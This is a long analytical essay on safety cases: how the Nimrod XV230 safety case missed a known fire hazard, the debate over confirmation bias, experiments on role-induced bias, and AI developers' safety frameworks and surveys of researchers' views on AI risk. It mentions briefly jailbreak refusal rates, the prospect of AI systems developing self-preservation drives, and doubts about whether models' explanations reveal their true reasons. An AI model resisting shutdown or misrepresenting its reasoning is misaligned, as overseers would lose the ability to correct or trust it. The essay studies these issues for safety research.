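Regulators usually demanded safety cases after a disaster. Barrell (1992), who ran the government's offshore safety division, traced Britain's approach to hazardous plants on land to an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough in 1974. The first compulsory safety cases followed in 1984, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry led to safety cases for offshore installations. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, describes how safety cases came to the railways after the Clapham Junction crash that same year.

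The older approach was to prescribe particular precautions. Kelly (2011), a safety engineer at the University of York, listed several problems that safety cases could address. Prescriptive rules often came without reasons, evidence was too scattered for anyone to judge easily whether it was complete, and developers knew more about their products than regulators did. A safety case makes the developer set out its assumptions for others to inspect. But the developer also has the most to gain from a favourable conclusion, and may have reached one before it starts writing.

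### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. Its makers created a fire risk in three steps. In about 1969 they ran a hot-air duct through a compartment beside a fuel tank. In about 1979 they added a cooling system to the duct, and in about 1989 they installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which could let fuel overflow. The hot-air pipes reached 400 degrees, and the compartment had no fire-extinguishing system.

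BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturers, began work on a safety case for the aircraft in April 2001, before military regulations made safety cases compulsory in September 2002. The work lasted until March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

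The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, three years after the crash. In its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. Some hazards, including H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot duct, were in both groups.

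At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and graded H73 "Tolerable". The people who flew and maintained the aircraft could have challenged that grade, but they had no part in writing the safety case and few knew it existed, as Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

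In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later its crew received warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a pilot flying above them reported that the aircraft had exploded. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on the duct. He also concluded that a competent safety case would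 have prevented the loss, which is more plausible than most such judgements made in hindsight because H73 was already on the list.

### Thirty years without a fire

Haddon-Cave blamed a "general malaise" for the failure. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The flying record was weaker evidence than it looked. Nimrods had no permanent refuelling equipment until about 1989, so about 20 of the 30 years provided almost no evidence about overflows during refuelling. That left about 12 years of relevant experience when BAE began work in 2001. If the fleet had faced a 1 in 20 chance each year of a fire from such an overflow, the chance of getting through 12 years without one would still have been about 54%. The record also contained warnings in the form of fuel leaks in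 the 1970s and 1980s, but these had not alarmed anyone. Haddon-Cave called this "the normalization of deviance", using Vaughan's phrase. The RAF then began flying the ageing aircraft harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

This was not entirely an honest mistake. Haddon-Cave found that BAE "deliberately did not disclose" to its customer how many hazards it had left open, and he called the story one of "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". But if BAE's staff also assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, they may have thought they were hiding only a gap in the paperwork rather than a known danger. The evidence for sincerity is better for the project team and QinetiQ, whose representatives Haddon-Cave described as "lulled into a false sense of security". He also rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and attributed the main problems to structure,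 culture and procedure.

### Does arguing for safety create bias?

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Many are failures of workmanship, such as using obscure language or giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. But he also complained that people wrote safety cases to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking why it might not be, which made the safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies".

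Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, regards this as a flaw in the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion one already holds. People writing a safety case know from the start what they have to conclude, and any complex system yields enough supporting evidence to fill a document without a hard look for flaws. The regulator then reads the system's history in the order and terms that its advocates chose, and may come to think as they do. This can happen even if nobody wants a particular answer, because the task itself directs their attention to supporting evidence. Leveson would prefer analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

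The argument has met scepticism from other safety engineers. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why, if confirmation bias was such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the US regulator's behalf did not suffer from it "in spades". Many of those engineers work for the manufacturers. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 weakened his objection. They suggest that avoiding safety cases does not protect against the bias, though they do not show that safety cases cause it, since the MAX went through a different kind of approval.

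Another post on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors show no systematic bias under either. This is one practitioner's experience, and comparing the two systems would not reveal a bias common to both. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins dismiss some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of this bias is "extremely difficult, or even impossible".

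Bias among the people who wrote the safety case is only part of the problem, because some safety work gives even an unbiased reader no reason to change their mind. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. If an activity would give the same reassuring result whether or not the system was safe, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the result should not change anyone's confidence. QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod work comes close to this, since a company that signs without reading would approve a dangerous aircraft as readily as a safe one. BAE's hazard list correctly recorded that nobody had finished assessing H73, but that information was lost when people treated the signature as a substitute for the list.

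A probatively blind activity can do harm even if everyone involved is diligent, because it takes up time and makes further checking look unnecessary. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe.

### The defence and the proposed repairs

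Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. In his 2017 speech he called them "invaluable" when used properly. His review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", bringing them in-house rather than outsourcing them to industry, and giving front-line crews and maintenance staff a major role. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two York specialists whose concerns he shared, wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and to mark where more work was needed. An author who follows this advice can list an unsolved hazard without defeating the document's purpose.

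*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also defends the method while accepting that people often use it badly. The Nimrod case supports that defence up to a point, since it broke most of the rules for a good safety case. But if defenders wait until after an accident to decide whether a safety case was good, they could explain away any failure by calling the safety case bad. Their argument would be stronger if they could identify bad safety cases beforehand.

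Recording counter-arguments is the most direct answer to Leveson. Engineers call these "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. One defeater for the Nimrod might have been that fuel can overflow during refuelling and run onto the duct. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want safety case writers to search vigorously for defeaters and record how they resolved each one, so that a reviewer can see the doubts as well as the argument. The writers would still have to think of the right defeater, and a team that already believes the aircraft is safe may record only those it can answer.

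Kelly observed that a safety case needs one person skilled at building the argument and another skilled at attacking it, and that the attacker is often missing. QinetiQ was the Nimrod project's independent adviser in title, but it never clarified its role and asked no intelligent questions at the main meetings. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint about railway audits to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove crash, saying that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

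A third repair is to put numbers on confidence. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims and its authors are 95% sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is only about 60% if the claims are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not. Writing "we are confident" beside every claim hides how the doubts add up. Bloomfield and Rushby would calculate a probability for the main conclusion, but only once the argument is logically sound, and mainly for less critical systems or to weigh the remaining doubts.

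There is little evidence that any of these repairs works. An earlier NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little reason to think that the methods then available for calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Their proponents usually offered a single worked example with a plausible answer, and seldom ran controlled experiments or checked the methods against past projects. Official guidance has changed. The Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, teaches the Nimrod pitfalls, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors an appendix on them. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional body, includes a chapter on avoiding bias in its guidance. Regulators and engineers evidently took the criticism seriously, but these documents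 do not establish that anyone now finds more hazards.

There is little evidence even for safety cases as a whole. Zotov cites an estimate that avoiding accidents in the North Sea saved more than twice what the safety-case regime cost. The estimate compares actual accidents with the number expected from past rates, so it includes the effects of any other improvements that followed Piper Alpha. Sujan et al. (2016) reviewed several industries and noted studies suggesting a lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee safety. Habli and colleagues point out that evidence is also lacking for most other safety activities. To test directly whether recording defeaters helps, researchers could give several teams the same flawed design, ask half of them to record defeaters, and count how many teams in each half find the flaw.

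### Safety cases for AI

AI developers began to borrow the idea without waiting for such tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 allows general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities only after a corporate body has judged its safety case adequate. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 did not require a full safety case but drew on the concept. In it, the company promised an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from a dangerous level of ability, and a "compelling case" that the threats it had not evaluated posed no substantial risk. Anthropic has since moved much of this work into its risk reports.

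Under both policies, the company's own decision-makers judge whether an argument is good enough, and neither policy says how sure they have to be. This is one of the main complaints in the critique by Collman and colleagues, published in a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in which authors speak for themselves. They want each developer to publish five things:

- its estimate of the total risk it is creating
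- how reliable it expects its safeguards to be
- how often its tests miss a danger or raise a false alarm
- how much remaining risk it will accept
- how it arrived at these figures

Collman and colleagues put particular weight on the total risk, because a developer can deal with every danger on its list and still face a large risk from dangers it has not thought of. "We have addressed all the pathways we know of" is therefore a much weaker claim than "we have addressed all the important ones", and they accuse developers of implying the stronger one. One of their examples is extreme persuasiveness. Anthropic acknowledged in its policy that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but left them out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the risk well enough. They reply that a poorly understood danger should still be included, since an assessment can show high uncertainty about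 it. They regard extreme persuasiveness as an obvious counter-example to the promised "compelling case" about unevaluated threats.

The Nimrod's safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, so neither a complete list nor a better allowance for unknown dangers would have saved it. Collman and colleagues describe a different source of unfounded confidence, failing to identify a hazard at all. That is harder to prevent because a reviewer cannot look up a hazard that nobody has written down.

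One objection to their demand for numbers is that a bad number can look more scientific than an honest phrase. They hold up NASA as an organisation that publishes estimates of catastrophic failure, but NASA managers once put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000. This example also supports their demand, because Feynman could show how implausible the figure was, and he could have done much less with "very low". Numbers are worth asking for mainly because outsiders can catch mistakes in them, and that does not depend on the untested methods for calculating confidence.

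Some of the critique depends on the belief, which many developers reject, that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. Collman and colleagues say readers can see the gaps without sharing this belief. That is fair for the missing error rates, but less so for their suspicion that an honest total would be unacceptable. They say they can only guess what mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism produced the gaps.

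In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object that AI developers use the term "safety case" without following the practice it refers to. They explain that in established practice, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology. Engineers turn that decision into a threshold, and a safety case then shows that a specific system meets the threshold in a specific setting. By their account, Google DeepMind's framework reverses this order by using a safety case to help set the target. They also criticise claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because the developers neither define "catastrophe" nor give a probability. They are mainly concerned about military use, where an official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that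 an AI system has met standards that nobody has applied to it.

The scale they offer for comparison, Safety Integrity Levels, shows how far apart the two fields are. At the lowest level, a protective function may fail 1% to 10% of the times people need it. At the highest, it may fail at most 0.01% of the time. A team would need about 30,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a safeguard meets the highest level. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, and that 8.5% failure rate would put it just inside the lowest level. The comparison is rough, because the test prompts were deliberately hostile and a developer can add other safeguards behind the model's refusals. But real attackers are also hostile, and they can try repeatedly.

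One reply is that AI developers can't yet meet this standard for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its uses or measure how often it would cause a catastrophe. On this view, a loose safety case is better than none because it gives critics an argument to attack. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that a system without a defined use should not be used in a weapon or a power station. They are probably right about those settings, but their argument is less useful for a chatbot that is already on sale.

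Their claim that defeaters have "long" since dealt with confirmation bias is less well supported. Engineers have had the technique for years, but no trial has shown that it removes the bias. Using the traditional terms more strictly would not be enough either. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had a specific aircraft, a known role, military regulations and an official category for tolerable risk, and they still put the fire hazard in that category.

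## Experiments on honest judgement under a conflict of interest

Accident inquiries can rarely settle whether a reassuring judgement was sincere, because people who privately doubted it often had reason to give the same answer. Experimenters can remove those reasons. They assign each person a side to argue for, then ask for a neutral estimate and pay for accuracy, so anyone who knowingly repeats the partisan answer risks losing money. If the estimates still favour each person's own side, most of the bias is probably honest.

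### The same case file from opposite sides

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of people negotiate over a road accident. One played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000, and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and knew that the other had the same pages. The economist David Autor describes the rest of the procedure in his lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006). Participants predicted how much a judge had awarded on the same evidence, and earned a $1 bonus if they came within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, with $10,000 in the case worth $1 in real money. If they didn't agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

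*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that in a series of experiments with randomly assigned roles, plaintiffs' predictions of the award averaged almost twice those of defendants. The paper's own experiment used the accident case with 98 business students, who earned money or points towards their grade for accurate predictions. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated in the ordinary way, plaintiffs expected on average $21,783 more than defendants did, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Across all 49 pairs, the two sides' expectations before negotiating differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

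The rewards for accuracy were small, so some participants may have just repeated their bargaining position. But the pairs who disagreed most kept paying legal fees instead of compromising, which suggests that participants believed what they said.

### Auditors and their clients

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five hypothetical cases with no clear answer under the accounting rules. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant.

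An eight-point difference is modest, but the auditors had been alerted to the risk of bias. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, nobody paid them for accuracy, so we can't tell from their answers whether they believed what they approved.

Moore and his co-authors tested 112 paid volunteers who were not auditors. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a fictional company, and each had an agent who advised on its value. The agents then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They earned an extra $3 if this valuation came within $3 million of the figure chosen by a panel of eight professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8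 million. Each average fell inside the price range that those agents had recommended openly, so privacy and a reward for accuracy had not moved them far from their public advice.

The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they did not know by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. In a follow-up experiment with another 112 volunteers, agents could bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts'. About 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all agents were that close. This is the overprecision that Moore and Healy described, in people who were also representing one side.

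Agents on a flat fee were biased even though they gained nothing from their client's success, and paying agents by results made no significant difference to their private valuations. However, the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay, so it could have missed a moderate effect. It also involved only a few dollars, so it provides little evidence about the effect of much larger sums.

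### Does the role have to come before the reading?

The 1995 accident experiment also tested how the bias arises. Some participants learned their role before they read the file, while others read it and made their predictions first, then learned their role just before negotiating. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. They report that participants who learned their role late showed no self-serving bias and settled more often.

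This suggests that much of the bias enters during reading, when people decide which facts are important. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to selective evaluation of information. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports earlier bargaining experiments in which negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, and extra background material made the bias worse.

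The benefit of reading first is less certain than the bias itself. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Pairs who knew their roles early again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. They still judged the replication successful, partly because biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the drop in settlements.

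*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) provides strong evidence that being assigned a side biases people's judgement. Spamann had 391 law students take randomly assigned roles in a mock Supreme Court case and then predict the result. About 50% of those who had argued for the petitioner expected the petitioner to win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against and 40% of those who had played a judge. Most of the students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. The 30-point gap between the two sides could arise even if 70% of the students were unaffected by their role.

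Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" for this bias. He cites *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2012), which found that the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour that side. A motive may start the process, but people then build a coherent story out of the evidence, and that story outlasts the motive. If that is right, telling a safety team that nobody will punish it for delaying a release may come too late to change how it sees the results.

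It would be better for someone with no part in the release to read the test results and write down a judgement before hearing the team's. Hiding the developer's name from that person would also help where possible. The team itself can't judge blind, because it knows whose model it is testing. Babcock and her co-authors conceded a similar limit to their finding, since people in a real road accident know from the start which side they are on. Changing the order of the questions isn't enough for someone who already has a stake. Some of Moore's auditors worked out their own valuation before judging the client's, and this made no significant difference to their approvals.

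An independent reader also depends on evidence that other people collected. Autor recounts a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which participants questioned suspects about a mock theft. The experimenters told one group of questioners that 80% of suspects were guilty and another group that 20% were. People who later heard recordings of the interviews judged 40% of suspects guilty in the first group and 30% in the second. The difference was only borderline, but it suggests that testers who expect a model to be safe may ask it easier questions. An outsider who reads only the transcripts would not see the questions they left out.

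### Warnings, lists and disclosure

Warning participants in the accident case about the bias changed neither the gap in predictions nor the rate of settlement. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. Spamann reminded some of his students that they were now giving an opinion as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among comparable students who did not. This is weak evidence that the reminder helped, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect.

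Asking people to write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. Babcock and colleagues did this with 23 of their 49 pairs, after the students had learned their roles and read the file:

| Average result | Ordinary negotiation | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Five-minute rounds needed | 4.1 | 2.4 |
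| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The remaining gap of $4,676 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but with so few pairs, the result is also compatible with a gap of about $16,000. Besides asking for a list, the instructions told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and told defendants that judges often award more, so some students may have adjusted their predictions because of the hint. That seems unlikely to explain the whole change, since warnings had failed before. Other experimenters have reduced overconfidence by having people list arguments against their own predictions.

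A safety team could do the equivalent by writing down why a claim might be wrong before stating how confident it is. This is close to recording defeaters in a safety case, and to the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed. The students had an easier task than a safety team, though, because every weakness in their case was somewhere in the 27 pages. Their lists also stayed private, so being candid did not weaken their position in the negotiation. Researchers may be less frank if they expect their list to appear in a system card, which is a reason to have them write one for internal use first.

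Spamann mentions another remedy, from a 2018 experiment by Mark Schweizer. Participants estimated the separate probabilities in a Bayesian calculation and then saw the result, and this eliminated the bias. A safety team could do the same if, before looking at a test's results, it estimated how often an unsafe model would pass. Schweizer's participants were not professionals, and the team's estimates could also be biased, but a reviewer could at least challenge them one at a time.

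Disclosure is the most common remedy for conflicts of interest in professional life, but it may backfire. In a 2002 article, summarised by the Management And Accounting Web, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued that investors who learn of an auditor's conflict do not know how far to discount the auditor's opinion, and that disclosure could make the auditors themselves more biased. One possible reason is that advisers who have given fair warning feel freer to exaggerate. Daylian Cain, in a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon, also describes many shortcomings of disclosure and suggests that some organisational settings make them worse. It is still useful for readers to know that a developer tested its own model, but disclosing this does not make the test results more reliable.

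### How far this applies to AI developers

None of these experiments involved staff at AI companies, so the same numbers may not apply there. Most participants were students or volunteers who spent about an hour on a problem that did not matter to them. AI researchers have more expertise, colleagues who argue with them, and a personal interest in avoiding a catastrophe. But they also have shares, careers and friendships that depend on the company for years.

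Expertise may not protect people's judgement from a conflict of interest. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people assigned to a role in which they had extensive experience were over-optimistic about the result. The law journal article *More Than a Feelin'* cites research on psychologists who assess criminal defendants. Given the same facts, those who believed the prosecution had hired them rated defendants as more dangerous than those who believed the defence had. Field evidence from pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania links biased ideas of fairness to deadlock. Autor points out that this evidence did not come from an experiment and that the negotiators may have been speaking strategically.

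Equity is the most obvious conflict of interest at an AI developer, but it may not distort belief the most. Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take a partisan position for money can explain it by the pay and keep their private opinion, while people who take it out of loyalty lack that explanation and may change their belief to match. They were speculating about why pay had so little effect in their experiment. If they are right, a sense of mission could be a powerful source of bias. Someone who thinks the world will be safer if their company stays ahead has a moral reason to conclude that its next model is ready, and this would not feel like a conflict of interest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can be compromised without realising it.

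An experimenter assigns roles at random, whereas people choose whether to join an AI company and whether to stay. Those choices can make a workforce more confident even if nobody's judgement is biased. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers think a planned release is too dangerous. If 10 of them resign, along with 8 of the other 80, the share who object falls from 20% to about 12%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey that finds a difference of opinion between staff and outsiders therefore does not by itself show bias.

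Selection can work in the other direction, because safety teams attract people who are worried about AI. Not everyone who stays seems complacent. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his former colleagues are "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned that September with a public warning, key staff who remained endorsed it.

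A researcher who fears AI in general can still be overconfident about a particular safeguard. She may think that superintelligence could kill everyone and still be too sure that the filter she built will stop this year's model from helping a terrorist. The experiments suggest looking for bias in claims like this, where people are judging their own side's case. Researchers could test for it by giving safety staff at several developers the same unlabelled test results, telling half that the model was their own company's and the other half that it was a rival's, and asking each person for a private estimate of the risk.

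### Bengio's case for leaving

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published an open letter urging safety-minded staff to quit, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. In it, he admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he writes. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would solve it in time, until the release of ChatGPT made this impossible to believe.

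Bengio does not make the same diagnosis of people who work at the companies now. He says he is not judging them, and asks them to reflect honestly on what they are part of. His argument is mainly about the effect of their work. He thinks safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He also rejects the claim that each company must win the race because only it would use the technology morally. To explain why people stay, he quotes Coxon's account of colleagues who have accepted that the race will happen and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible. These colleagues see the danger and are resigned to it, which is almost the opposite of unfounded confidence.

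The best reply to Bengio, which he partly concedes, is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to change what a company does. They can also object before a release, when an outsider may not know there is anything to object to. Benton describes a further worry among his former colleagues that less conscientious people would replace them if they left. And if the most alarmed researchers are the ones who follow Bengio's advice, the teams that write safety claims lose the members most likely to dispute those claims.

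Bengio could answer that access is of little use if it does not change decisions, and that researchers who stay for the sake of their influence have a motive to overestimate it. He also has a stake, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing what he regards as safer AI, and wants people to join organisations like it. His experience of once misjudging the risk is useful testimony about how such reasoning feels, but it can't show how common such reasoning is among today's staff.

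The experiments suggest separating two jobs that insiders now often combine, collecting the evidence about a model and deciding how much it proves. Collecting the evidence requires access, but it needs to be judged by people who don't share the company's hopes. The experiments don't show whether insiders should resign. Benton left to work on judging evidence at METR, but he also warned that the frontier of AI development is "invisible to everyone outside the companies", so outside judges will depend on what the companies let them see.

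## What surveys and forecasting records show about researchers' beliefs

Surveys of machine-learning researchers include some people who build AI, a group missing from the conflict-of-interest experiments. But the surveys are mostly about the long-run future, such as when machines will outperform humans or whether they might cause human extinction. A safety claim is about one system or safeguard, so answers about extinction are only indirect evidence of researchers' confidence in it.

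### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues the year before, and offered each $50 to respond. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15% among working email addresses. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. But 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more.

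AI Impacts also gave each respondent, at random, one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

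The answers about losing control should not be the highest, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each question, but with samples this large, chance would produce such a gap in the means less than one time in a hundred. Perhaps naming a specific route to disaster made it easier to imagine.

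Such framing effects were even larger for dates. Respondents who gave the year by which AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave the probability of this happening within a fixed number of years implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published curves also depend on how analysts fit a distribution to each answer and then combine the results.

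Grace and her co-authors mention a more extreme case from another research team, in which college graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, estimated the extinction risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower than graduates who did not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that someone who really meant one in a million would probably have written 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought about the subject a lot give similar or slightly higher figures. This reasonably supports the general finding that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it does not make the 5% figure reliable enough to use in a calculation.

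### Who answered

Because 85% of the researchers did not respond, the results could be badly off if those who did were unusually worried. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Most persuasively, respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, so that figure did not come from worried enthusiasts. By comparison, a larger survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%.

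A survey contacted all 2,652 authors at two leading conferences in 2018. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents had less influential publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. If the same is true of later surveys, they under-represent industry, which produces most safety claims.

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 912 respondents whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% thought this more likely than not. A developer who cites a model's own explanation as evidence that it is well behaved is therefore relying on something most of these researchers doubted would be possible. However, the question was about ordinary users, and a developer with full access to a model can do more than ask it to explain itself.

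Researchers' opinion on the speed of development seems to have shifted since 2023. That year, 35% of survey respondents said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% said faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The size of the shift is uncertain because favouring a slowdown is not quite the same as feeling optimistic about one.

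### Do experts know the safety arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on the reasons for this disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading conference, and about 10% responded. His sample of 111 was mainly academic. From the percentages he gives, it seems to have included only about 14 people from industry and 8 safety researchers who stated their occupation.

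About 77% of Field's experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet many did not know basic AI safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

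Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and expected people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

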